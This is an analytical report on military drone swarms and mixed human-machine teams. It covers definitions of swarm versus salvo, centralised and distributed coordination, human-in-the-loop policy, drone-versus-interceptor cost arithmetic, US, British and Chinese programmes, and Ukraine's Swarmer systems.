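# Teams of software and robotic agents in future warfare, and the problems of coordinating them

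## What counts as a swarm or a mixed team

Armed forces are learning to use robots and software agents in groups. The robots include pilotless aircraft, small boats and ground vehicles, while the software agents draft plans, search for information or guard a network. A group can do work that no member could do alone, such as mapping a whole valley in the time one drone would need to map a corner of it, and it can continue after losing a few members. Research on these groups borrows from the biology of ants and starlings, whose simple individual reactions produce complex collective behaviour. The approach also has a military precedent in the horse archers of the fourth century, who converged on an enemy from several directions at once.

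The vocabulary is still unsettled. JAPCC's *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, found no official definition of "swarm" and several communities of users who each needed a different one. Journalists apply the word to almost any group of drones. The definition matters because it affects whether anyone can be said to have used a swarm in war yet, and how well it worked.

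### Agents and teams

An *agent* is a system that senses its surroundings, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without step-by-step instruction. Agency comes in degrees. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four abilities: operating without direct human intervention, responding to changes in the environment, taking the initiative towards an objective, and communicating with people and other systems. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, leaves out communication and keeps the other three. The shorter list is better here because a machine can be an agent without being able to cooperate. A drone under constant remote piloting is not an agent, however advanced the aircraft, because the pilot chooses its actions.

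A *software agent* works only through computers and networks. It senses by querying databases and reading message feeds, and it acts by sending files, commands or further queries. A *robotic agent* has a physical body, so its battery can run down, it can lose radio contact, and it can collide with its neighbours.

A *mixed team* is a group in which software agents, robotic agents and people depend on one another to complete a task. The Australian article argues that the people and machines in such a team have "aligned" goals rather than shared ones. For example, an officer might need to judge whether a valley is passable, while the drone overhead maximises a quantity such as the area it photographs per minute. Somebody has to choose that quantity, and the team works only to the extent that maximising it serves the officer's purpose.

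Many designs for mixed teams include an *orchestrator*, software that turns a commander's intent into tasks and assigns them to agents. DIU (2026), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an orchestrator that could translate spoken, typed or touch input into instructions for a whole fleet of vehicles. It would replace an arrangement in which, according to Breaking Defense (2026), each drone needs at least one trained operator to steer it by remote control through all but the most basic tasks. For software agents, the word refers more narrowly to the control loop that splits a job into parts and hands them to *subagents*, which are further copies of the system or specialised helpers.

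### Swarm or salvo

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposes a working definition of a swarm as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. The main test for a *swarm* is whether a member changes its action because of what another member did or reported. Machines that merely set off together are a *salvo*. If one machine drops out halfway, the rest of a salvo continue as before, but in a swarm another member does something different as a result.

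The machines in a swarm can influence each other through a computer that sits between them, so they need no direct link. The influence doesn't count if it passes through a person who makes every adjustment by hand; Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think that a group with a human as its central controller is arguably no longer a swarm. The machines must also respond to each other, not just to their surroundings. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* points out that engineers could easily give the drones in a salvo some ability to turn back or change route when they meet jamming. Those drones would still be a salvo, because they respond to the jamming and not to each other.

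Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the drones had no decision-making autonomy, since an external computer commanded each one. The choreography was fixed, so a missing drone would only have left a dark spot in the picture. A show is harder to classify if its drones can dodge one another. A drone that swerves to avoid its neighbour has, strictly, changed its action because of another member, but the swerve only keeps the machines apart and adds nothing to the picture. It seems best to say that such a show has a trace of coordination, and to accept that coordination under this test is a matter of degree.

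A salvo of preprogrammed missiles is not a swarm, even if skilful planning makes them arrive from four directions in the same second, because the missiles do not coordinate in flight. Nor were the 13 crude drones that attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 a swarm, although some Western media called it the first swarm attack. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* used the term "loose formation" instead. CEPA's *Drone swarms herald an age of excitement and angst* likewise objects to reports of Russian "swarms" over Ukraine, because these were many one-way drones that did not communicate with each other.

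Whether a group of drones counts as a swarm depends on how its members coordinate, so three drones can qualify when a thousand do not. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report on Ukrainian drones that decide among themselves the order in which they act and adapt when one member's battery runs low. The description comes from Swarmer, the company that wrote the software. If it is accurate, these groups are swarms.

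One pilot who switches between ten drones is not flying a swarm. Each drone holds its course or circles until the pilot comes back to it, and what one drone discovers affects the others only through the pilot's decisions. A better interface does not make the group a swarm, because a single application can now send commands to many drones at once without the drones coordinating at all (Verbruggen, 2021, *Drone swarms*). RUSI calls the general arrangement "single operator, multi-platform" and considers the term the best description of most current technology.

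The last case involves only software agents, with no robots. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning program that assigns supply, strike options and intelligence collection to separate subagents and merges their results. The group counts as coordinated if one subagent's report changes what another does, for example if the program sends the strike options back for revision because the supply subagent reported a fuel shortage. Combining the three answers is not enough. "Team of software agents" describes the group better than "swarm", and it becomes part of a mixed team once staff officers and the program rely on each other's work.

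The JAPCC article instead defines a swarm by the coordinated behaviour an observer sees, because someone defending a base cannot see the software inside approaching drones. It leaves the number of machines, their autonomy and the human role to narrower sub-terms, and advises treating any group that seems to act together as a swarm until proven otherwise. This is sensible for the defender, but much less useful for anyone who wants to know what the group will do when its plan breaks down, because a well-rehearsed salvo and a true swarm can look identical until then.

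### Size, autonomy and coordination

Much of the confusion comes from treating three independent scales as one: how many machines there are, how much each can do without a person, and how far they adjust to one another. There is no agreed minimum size for a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found some experts who would call two robots a swarm and others who wanted at least forty. A machine can also be highly autonomous without belonging to a group. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Olympic show had a great many machines, but they had almost no individual autonomy and barely adjusted to one another. In 2014, by contrast, Harvard researchers built a swarm of about a thousand very simple robots that could do little individually but worked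 together to arrange themselves into shapes.

Published definitions of a swarm often measure something other than coordination. Built In's *What Is a Drone Swarm?* (2026) counts aerial light shows among the uses of swarms, which substitutes size for coordination. Air & Space Magazine was right about Syria, but its definition begins with artificial intelligence driving the aircraft, which concerns autonomy. RUSI describes swarms as the software and hardware that let one operator control several platforms. That is a ratio of people to machines, and it may improve without any coordination between the machines. Verbruggen notes that media and think-tank accounts of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh reported swarms, but the drones were remotely controlled or flying programmed routes. Her conclusion that no true swarm existed on any battlefield was fair in early 2021, before the Ukrainian systems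 appeared. A definition based on size could easily miss those systems, since most missions use three drones and some as many as eight, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

### Who does the coordinating

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* uses a mapping job to consider whether a swarm is one agent or many. Suppose each drone photographs its own strip of ground. If a drone fails and its strip stays blank, the paper tentatively describes the group as many individual agents. If the other drones divide the missing strip among themselves, the group behaves more like a single agent with a single goal. By the test above, the drones in the first case are only a salvo. The second case raises the further question of where the decision to divide the strip is made.

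Under *central* coordination, every drone reports to one planner, which assigns each drone its task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control. The planner has information from the whole group, so it can quickly find a good division of the work, but this requires heavy radio traffic. If a mapping drone crashes, the planner reassigns its strip. If only the radio link to that drone breaks, the drone can finish its current strip but receives no new one, and the planner has no way to determine whether it has crashed. If the planner fails, all the drones stop receiving tasks. Designers can limit the disruption by setting a rule for succession in advance, such as lowest tail number or highest altitude, provided the successor carries the equipment to lead. Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026) reports that central control over mobile phone networks has been the usual method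 in civilian work with several drones. Fraunhofer engineers are developing a decentralised alternative that is less open to interference.

In a *hierarchical* structure, the twelve drones might have three leaders with three followers each. If a leader is lost, its followers have no direction, at least until one of them takes over, while the other eight drones keep mapping. If a leader loses its link to the level above, its squad can finish its current task but cannot adjust to what the other squads find. Every order also passes through an extra stage, and the delay grows with the size of the group. One expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that the structure works particularly well in small groups.

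*Distributed* coordination has no planner. The drones exchange messages and reach a common decision by voting or by bidding for strips, or they watch their neighbours and react. No single loss can stop the group, and an enemy who captures one drone has not captured the rest. *Commanding the Swarm*, a 2015 War on the Rocks article by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, adds that a group which coordinates by observation alone is immune to direct jamming of its communications. However, agreement may take several rounds of messages. If broken links split the twelve drones into two halves, each half may treat the other as lost and map the whole district. The people in charge also cannot necessarily predict what a particular drone will do.

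Few systems need to be only one of these types. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm that settles its shared data by consensus while following a leader along the route. Scharre suggests that the best swarm would coordinate centrally when it had enough bandwidth and otherwise rely on local decisions.

### Command, control and the loop

All of this concerns how machines deal with one another, whereas command and control brings in people. Soldiers usually treat the phrase as a single term, but its two parts differ. *Command* sets the intent and the initial conditions, and *control* adjusts them as events unfold. Richard and colleagues value this division because it doesn't specify who performs either function, so one can describe a machine taking over some of the control before deciding whether doctrine allows it. The US Air Force encountered the distinction when it tested 103 small Perdix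 drones. Planners asked for a flight plan for each aircraft, but the drones worked out their own paths in the air, so the planners had to learn to specify a box of airspace for the group instead. The planners exercised command by setting the box, and the drones exercised control by choosing their paths inside it.

Military officers use "control" to mean an authority that a commander holds and can delegate, while engineers often use it to mean just the algorithm that moves the robots. How much of the commander's intent the algorithm can act on depends on the technology, which is changing. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it reasonable to tell a swarm to go somewhere and take pictures, but not to "take that hill". The orchestrators that the US Defense Innovation Unit wants would narrow the gap between what a commander intends and what the algorithm can act on.

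Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which decision is meant. With a person *in* the loop, the machine waits for approval. With a person *on* the loop, it proceeds unless the person stops it. A person *out of* the loop has no chance to intervene. American policy instead uses the terms autonomous and semi-autonomous. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a person on the loop still counts as autonomous. Just Security matches the person in the loop to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has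 selected.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials often say it does. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase as open to dispute as the "meaningful human control" that many diplomats prefer. A White House memorandum in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive that sets this policy within 90 days.

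The hardware does not determine whether an operator is in the loop or on it either. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. In a team, the answer can also differ from one decision to the next. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems and have an interest in how those systems are perceived, describe a Ukrainian command centre in *NATO Drones*. Software there helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, based on location, payload and chances of survival, and the operator then confirms the target and decides whether to engage. The operator is firmly in the loop for the attack, but the software already plays a large part in choosing the drone, which shapes what the operator sees and what options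 remain.

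## The case for expecting wars to be fought by such teams

The forecast that coordinated machines will do much of the fighting is about 25 years old, and it began as a forecast about human soldiers. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000) proposed that armies should reorganise into many small, dispersed units that would converge on an opponent from all directions, strike, scatter and converge again. Soldiers were to do the swarming, with help from tools such as drones, precision weapons and advanced communications.

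Arquilla and Ronfeldt sorted fighting into four forms: the chaotic melee, the massed formation, manoeuvre and swarming. A melee requires the least information and swarming the most, because a swarm's dispersed units can converge only if they have fast and robust communications. In their historical examples of swarming, British fighter squadrons succeeded in the Battle of Britain, but the German submarines that hunted convoys in packs lost the Battle of the Atlantic. Arquilla and Ronfeldt think information operations played a crucial part in both outcomes.

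Paul Scharre applied the idea to robots in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), which suggested that swarms of cooperating machines could bring greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield. In *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), he argued that swarming requires each member to process a lot of information quickly and the commander to treat each member as relatively expendable. Both are hard with people and much easier with cheap robots.

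The argument also became more deterministic as later writers repeated it. Arquilla and Ronfeldt described four forms that had existed throughout history, with mass and manoeuvre alternating in importance over the last two centuries. In Scharre's retelling, each form is superior to the one before. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet*, go further and claim that each true step defeats its predecessor and that swarming is the next step. The history does not support that much confidence. The Zulu army of 1879 had a sophisticated swarming doctrine, but the British Army beat it after suffering one early defeat.

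The third strand came from the US Army Research Laboratory and brought in software agents. In *The Internet of Battle Things*, Kott, Swami and West (2016) argued that sensors, vehicles and weapons should be like household devices in the consumer "internet of things", which are more useful when they are smarter and more useful still when they can communicate with each other. They expected such networks to dominate warfare in 20 to 30 years, between 2036 and 2046. In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, Kott (2018) added "disembodied, cyber robots" that would defend networks, check and merge information, and advise both soldiers and physical robots. The team would then include software agents, robots and people. Kott assumed that people would control the munitions rather than let machines attack on their own authority, but admitted that nobody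 could predict what other countries would decide.

Kott and his colleagues acknowledged the obstacles. The network would have to manage itself almost entirely, the enemy would be inside it, and human attention would be scarcer than radio bandwidth. Participants at the planning meeting behind the 2016 article guessed that software would have to compress the data by a factor of around a million billion before people could use it.

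Together, these texts contain an argument with five premises. Many cheap machines beat a few expensive ones. There are too few operators to steer every machine. Jamming cuts the links to those operators, so machines must make decisions on board. Machines that decide for themselves act faster, and the faster side wins. Rivals will adopt whatever works, so any army that abstains will fall behind.

### Cheap machines in large numbers

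American interest in cheap machines began with worry about shrinking fleets. According to Scharre, the peacetime budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22 and 27 per cent after inflation between 2001 and 2008, yet the number of ships fell by a tenth and the number of aircraft by a fifth. In *The Coming Swarm* (2014), he argued that large numbers of low-cost systems could overwhelm an enemy's defences and so shift the financial pressure onto the enemy.

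Russia's bombardment of Ukraine provides the best evidence. *Drone Saturation* (Jensen and Atalan, 2025) interprets it as a shift towards attrition through sheer numbers. According to Kasapoğlu's Hudson Institute report, *Ukraine's Drone War*, Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. He puts the price of one Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000. Western interceptors cost from $450,000 for an IRIS-T missile to about $3.7 million for a PAC-3, the most advanced Patriot missile.

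Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones that cost $25,000 each, or $2.5 million in total. Let *c* be the price of an interceptor and *p* the chance that one shot stops a drone. A defender who fires at each drone until a shot stops it needs 1/*p* shots on average, so stopping a drone costs *c*/*p* on average. The defender spends less than the attacker only if *c*/*p* is below the price of a drone. The table uses *p* = 1 for the expensive missiles, which is generous, and leaves out the laser's running costs. The prices of the cheap interceptor and the laser are invented for illustration.

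| Defence against 100 drones | Cost per drone stopped | Total cost | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS-T missiles, every shot hits | $450,000 | $45 million | $18 |
| PAC-3 missiles, every shot hits | $3.7 million | $370 million | $148 |
| $10,000 interceptors, half the shots hit | $20,000 | $2 million | $0.80 |
| One $10 million laser that stops all 100 | $100,000 | $10 million | $4 |

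With the two missiles, the attacker spends far less than the defender. With a cheap interceptor, the defender spends less, even if half the shots miss. An interceptor that hits half the time breaks even at a price of $12,500, and one that hits four times in five breaks even at $20,000.

Almost all of the laser's cost, by contrast, comes before the first shot. It loses money against 100 drones, breaks even at 400 and gains with every drone after that. But it protects only the area within its reach. A country with twenty such areas to protect would need twenty lasers, which would not pay for themselves until 8,000 drones had come within range, roughly the number Russia launched in the whole of May 2026. Jensen and Atalan recommend that Ukraine combine several layers of affordable defence, including lasers, and strike the factories and launch sites.

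The ratio can also mislead because it leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Firing a $450,000 missile is sensible if it saves a power station worth far more. But the ratio does show how long each side can continue. Firing an IRIS-T missile at each of the 8,000 drones and decoys would have cost $3.6 billion in one month, even if enough missiles existed, while the attacker spent at most about $200 million. Kasapoğlu thinks Moscow aims to exhaust Ukraine's limited stock of interceptors.

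Large numbers of cheap drones beat defences for as long as the defences remain costly. They do not make expensive weapons obsolete, because a cruise missile still flies faster and carries a heavier payload. Drone prices could also rise, because Ukraine's drone industry relies heavily on Chinese components and materials.

None of this arithmetic requires the drones to coordinate. A salvo and a swarm of the same size cost the same to build, and a swarm gains only if the way its members adjust to one another makes them harder to stop or wastes fewer of them. RUSI reports evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, which suggests that organisation may matter. But RUSI attributes this to a lack of mission-planning software, and better planning before launch would not turn a salvo into a swarm.

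### Too few operators

The Economist reported in *Stronger together* (2026) that even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a preprogrammed path. RUSI says each Ukrainian operator has a supporting crew of drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly. Ukraine trained only 5,000 operators last year. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the country's drone production rose from about 5,000 in 2022 to 4.5 million a year by 2025. Scharre had predicted a decade earlier that piloting every machine remotely would require too many people and slow operations down.

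The figure of six covers maintenance as well as control. Suppose one of the six is the pilot and the other five do everything else. If the pilot takes charge of ten drones, the ten still need fifty supporters, and the crew per drone falls only from 6 to 5.1. The saving may be larger, because the supporters could probably share some of their work too. But even if the drones coordinate in the air, people still have to load their batteries and drive them to the front.

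Coordination between machines is also only one way to let a pilot control more vehicles. A 2007 study predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five, even with perfect autonomy, whereas RUSI says that one person can now control 100. Better planning software and autopilots can achieve much of this increase without any drone reacting to another. The shortage of operators is therefore at least as strong an argument for more autonomy and better interfaces as it is for swarms.

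### Jamming and decisions on board

If an enemy jams the radio link, a remotely piloted drone is useless or even harmful. Kott took this reasoning furthest, applying it to software as well as robots. If the connection keeps failing, an army cannot defend a vehicle's computers from a central office or rely on a powerful computer far from the front, and the soldiers nearby are unlikely to have the time or skill to defend them. A software agent that defends them must therefore run on the vehicle and do most of its work alone.

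*Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, described Ukrainian drones that use computer vision to keep going when satellite navigation fails or their links are cut. RUSI notes that processors and cameras for autonomous navigation now cost so little that armies can treat them as consumable, like ammunition.

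However, jamming can cut the link between two drones as well as the link between a drone and its pilot. This is the weakest point in the argument. Swarming depends on communications more than the other three forms of fighting that Arquilla and Ronfeldt described, so an enemy who jams everything forces single machines to act more autonomously while making swarms less feasible. Caine's example was of single drones that finish the job alone.

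Defenders of swarms argue that neighbouring drones need only short links, which may hold when the long link to headquarters fails. Bates and Quick imagine a group that keeps a shared picture over such links while its operators are cut off. Drones can also coordinate by sight. Russia's V2U drones have wings of different colours, and each drone takes its turn according to what it sees the one before it do. The method is fragile, because a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may go before its turn and cause those after it to do the same. According to The Economist, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because of the radio networks that larger groups need to share data.

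Armies have also found ways to keep human pilots in control. Russia flies some drones on fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Ukraine's sea drones have done enough damage to reshape the war in the Black Sea, and Kasapoğlu attributes their success to satellite links that let operators on shore steer them throughout the mission. The operators could adapt to changing conditions and make judgement calls, and Ukraine could field the boats sooner than if it had needed to develop and certify fully autonomous ones.

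### Speed

Caine told the same conference in September 2026 that advantage will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first. Military thinkers have long held this idea, usually in the form of the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). Kasapoğlu uses "hyperwar" to mean a conflict in which software accelerates that loop to machine speed.

Part of the gain comes from not having to ask permission. Scharre's example is the London riots of 2011, in which rioters used BlackBerry phones to share the positions of police barricades, then dispersed and regrouped elsewhere. They could react faster than the police because no rioter had to ask anyone before changing direction. A swarm should have the same advantage if its commander directs only the overall mission.

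But faster decisions help only where deciding is the slow step. By Kasapoğlu's figures, a drone boat travelling at 30 knots takes about five hours to get from Odesa to Sevastopol, so a minute's thought by the operator hardly matters unless the boat meets another fast machine at close range, when it matters a great deal. People also steered the boats in the naval campaign that Kasapoğlu describes in most detail, so his report supports a narrower conclusion than its subtitle, *The Rise of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar*.

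Speed also makes mistakes worse. Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy does not compensate for unreliable information and can bring on its consequences faster. Once a drone is in contested airspace and its communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct bad information. Sending people more information faster can also cause problems. Arquilla and Ronfeldt mention exercises with a highly digitised US Army force in which the volume of incoming data at times badly weakened command, because the Army had added the technology without reorganising around it.

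### Imitation by rivals

Much of the technology behind swarms comes from the commercial sector, so no government can keep it to itself. In a 2015 opinion piece summarised by his employer, the Washington think tank CNAS (2015), Scharre suggested that rivals might adopt swarms sooner than the United States because they had fewer expensive aircraft and ships to protect and fewer institutional habits to overcome.

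China is the usual example. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), the Chinese military has discussed since at least 2020 how one command node could coordinate dozens of drones. In 2021 it identified swarming as an area in which it could surpass the United States despite having inferior drones overall. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, as saying that Chinese thinking on swarm tactics was not fully realised but was more mature than that on teaming drones with crewed vehicles. CEPA reports that Iran has a programme, Mass Flight, that aims to make Shahed drones swarm.

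These are only plans, whereas the premise is that rivals will adopt what works, and nobody has yet shown in a major war that large swarms work better than large salvos. Armies can also copy what their rivals intend to do. CNA (2025), an American defence research organisation, found Chinese military researchers closely following American drone development and searching US defence publications for weaknesses, while American analysts cite Chinese ambitions as a reason to hurry. Both sides could end up with swarms because the other was planning them. The forecast would then come true, but that would be poor evidence for the reasoning behind it.

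### Who is acting on the forecast

The United States has reorganised twice in 2026 to get more uncrewed systems. In June, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) put one official in charge of developing and buying most of them. The portfolio explicitly includes swarming software but leaves out the largest existing programmes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the document that adversaries together make millions of uncrewed systems each year and that the United States had been slow to field them at scale.

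On 30 September Hegseth announced something larger, an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to build it. Hegseth chose the name because he compared cheap drones defeating expensive older weapons to the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in heavy armour, although France later won the war.

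The team's timetable is tight. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memorandum of 30 November by the team's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, and reports on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They want to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law. Under the memorandum, the defence secretary could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act, so the team could start without a new law, though perhaps not with everything it wants.

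West and Strasiser describe the command's mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". They emphasize large numbers and low cost, and do not include coordination among the machines in the mission, although the Pentagon's separate orchestrator competition shows some interest in it. Caine's warning two weeks before the announcement did not depend on swarms either. He said American troops must assume that autonomous systems will hunt them, and he asked for a mix of cheap and expensive capabilities.

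British plans use the word "swarm" more freely. The Defence Investment Plan, as RUSI quotes it, promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that this year's Army Warfighting Experiment concentrated on large groups of drones working together, and that Australian and American troops took part. RUSI judges that technology that lets one operator control several machines offers gains sooner than full collective intelligence. It also says that Britain has been reluctant to buy drones in large numbers because it fears they will soon be obsolete.

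In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, announced that a dozen companies were working on drone swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of that year. By March 2026, several suppliers were deploying swarming systems on a small scale, according to The Economist. Fedorov, now defence minister, wants ground robots to take over all supply work at the front, and President Zelenskyy has announced that the military will receive 50,000 ground vehicles in 2026. A ground robot can be very useful without belonging to a swarm, for example by carrying water and ammunition along a set route.

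There is less public evidence about China, and most of it is second-hand. CNA, an American research organization, describes how Chinese forces might launch swarms from land, ships or aircraft in a war over Taiwan, but this is its own scenario, not a Chinese plan. Some popular images of Chinese drone swarms come from light shows.

### Many machines or coordinated machines

Scharre warned in 2015 that "a deluge is not a swarm", and most of the evidence is of a deluge. Ukraine's production figures, Russia's monthly launches and the price of a Shahed all show that armies now use machines in enormous numbers, but not whether those machines coordinate. According to Fink and Westlake, Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, but that total does not show how many of the missions involved drones that adjusted to one another.

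Evidence for coordinated machines in war is much smaller in scale. RUSI judges that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. In August 2025, Bates and Quick had seen no true swarm anywhere, but their definition excludes any group that follows a leader drone. The small Ukrainian groups probably count as swarms under a looser definition, which requires only that the drones adjust to one another. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25.

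The positive case for coordination therefore rests largely on reasoning. Bates and Quick ask the reader to imagine two groups of 500 drones. In one, a single operator runs rehearsed formations and each drone picks a nearby opponent for itself. In the other, the drones share a picture of the situation and divide the targets, one each. The second group should waste less and adapt better when something unexpected happens. This seems right, but the example assumes that the sharing works while the enemy is trying to stop it. Specialists convened by the Army laboratory a decade ago concluded that methods based on game theory became computationally intractable for teams of hundreds of agents (Mait, Poree and colleagues, 2017, *2015 Army Science Planning and Strategy Meeting Series*). Even if each of 100 drones chooses among only three headings, the group has about 5 × 10^47 combined choices. Designers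 avoid the problem by settling for a good division of work instead of the best one.

A sceptic can thus accept nearly everything in the argument and still expect autonomy in single drones to matter more. A drone that navigates, recognises its target and returns without help eases the shortage of pilots and keeps working under jamming, and it doesn't need to coordinate with other drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, is working to let vast numbers of drones fly and find targets on their own. Bates and Quick reply that a crowd of clever drones will not act as one unless the drones can continuously agree on what is happening. That is true, but many tasks may not require them to act as one. If a hundred drones each search a separate square of a map, a fixed plan works almost as well as a swarm until some of them fail. Coordination is most useful when losses are heavy and hard to predict,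 but communication links are also likely to break in those conditions.

So far, the large number of small drones in Ukraine has mostly helped defenders, who can watch and attack from a safe distance. Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that swarms could make offensives viable again if commanders have a clear concept for using them. The Economist also thinks this is possible. If they are right, an army whose only advantage is numbers would struggle against one whose machines can concentrate quickly.

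Some of the people making these predictions have a professional or financial interest in them. Fink and Westlake develop the systems they recommend. Bates founded a company that licenses the software infrastructure that she and Quick say is missing. Jensen (2023), in *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative*, called himself a "shameless swarming enthusiast". The Pentagon office responsible for command, control and communications sponsored the original RAND study, which concluded that communications would decide future wars. RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* reports that many of the more than 230 defence start-ups founded since 2022 work on drones and the digital systems behind them, and that those developing swarms are waiting for bigger European orders. West, who is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, now leads the effort to create the new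 command.

People with a stake in a forecast can still be right, and those closest to the technology often know the most about it. But their admissions are more informative than their slogans. Swarmer's stated goal is to replace all drone operators. For *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) spoke to the company and reviewed other interviews to find out how close that was. She saw clear progress but found no one willing to predict when it would happen.

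## Robotic swarms in combat and in trials

The best-documented swarms in combat are the small groups of Ukrainian drones that run Swarmer's software. Most public knowledge of them comes from a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report and the company's statements.

### What Swarmer's drones settle among themselves

In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone flies with two drones that carry explosives. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, which summarises the Journal's account, a person marks an area and the reconnaissance drone maps a route to the Russian position. Once the drones have identified a target, the person authorises the attack. The drones then decide which of them will attack and when, and if one fails, the others take over its task.

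That takeover makes the group a swarm, though a small one whose members have limited freedom. They choose the order and timing of an attack, while a person decides where it happens and whether it happens at all.

With three drones, the software cuts the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a pilot. That is still one person per drone, but the same crew would be much more efficient with eight drones.

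Reports differ on the number of missions. SAN attributes the figure of "more than a hundred" to a Ukrainian officer describing his own unit's use over the previous year, while The Decoder gives the same figure for the system as a whole. SAN's version seems more plausible because Swarmer's own totals are far higher: more than 10,000 missions in SAN's account, and more than 100,000 since April 2024 by the time Kryzhanivska wrote about the company two years later.

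A hundred thousand missions in two years is about 137 a day. Reaching that total would take 500 units, each using the software as often as the officer's unit did. That many units may exist, but it seems likelier that the company also counts missions with little coordination. Swarmer has been listed on Nasdaq since March 2026 and benefits from a large number, but a listed company can get into legal trouble for inventing figures, so the total probably measures something real.

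Early on, according to SAN, the drones overloaded their networks by sending one another too much information. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others and can decide without a leader. That standard is demanding for a radio network because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of drones. Three drones form three pairs, eight form 28, and 25, the most that Swarmer has reportedly tested, form 300.

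Kupriienko says that one swarm can now include up to 690 drones, split into groups by purpose. No public evidence shows that a swarm of that size has been used in combat. He adds that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread, and that Swarmer has spent the past six or seven months preparing groups of ten or more small drones for operational use. The company also put its software into ground vehicles two years ago, but the vehicles still have trouble navigating by themselves.

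How much the person decides also varies. Alex Fink, who runs Swarmer's American business, described two arrangements in an AFP report that Kyiv Post published as *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* In one, the software brings several drones to an area and human pilots then fly them manually, so any coordination covers only the journey. In the other, people select the targets and the drones attack on their own. Fink said nobody could yet trust the technology to decide what counts as a valid target.

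People have less control in Kupriienko's example than in the missions that the Journal described, where someone approved the attack after the drones had found a target. He imagines ten drones with orders to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in a designated area. The person who assigns the task is responsible for making sure that the area contains no civilians, as with rocket artillery. Kupriienko also says that an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". If so, people have to make most of their judgements before launch.

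### Routine use and mass use

The Decoder reported that Ukraine "routinely deploys" swarms, but Ukrainian officers who spoke to AFP in 2026 were more cautious. Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said swarm projects were growing but not large, and that "mass deployment is possible in the coming years". Danylo Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, said swarms were "currently in the testing phase". At a conference on drone autonomy in Lviv, the military expert Yury Fedorenko said everyone he talked to wanted to know where the swarms were.

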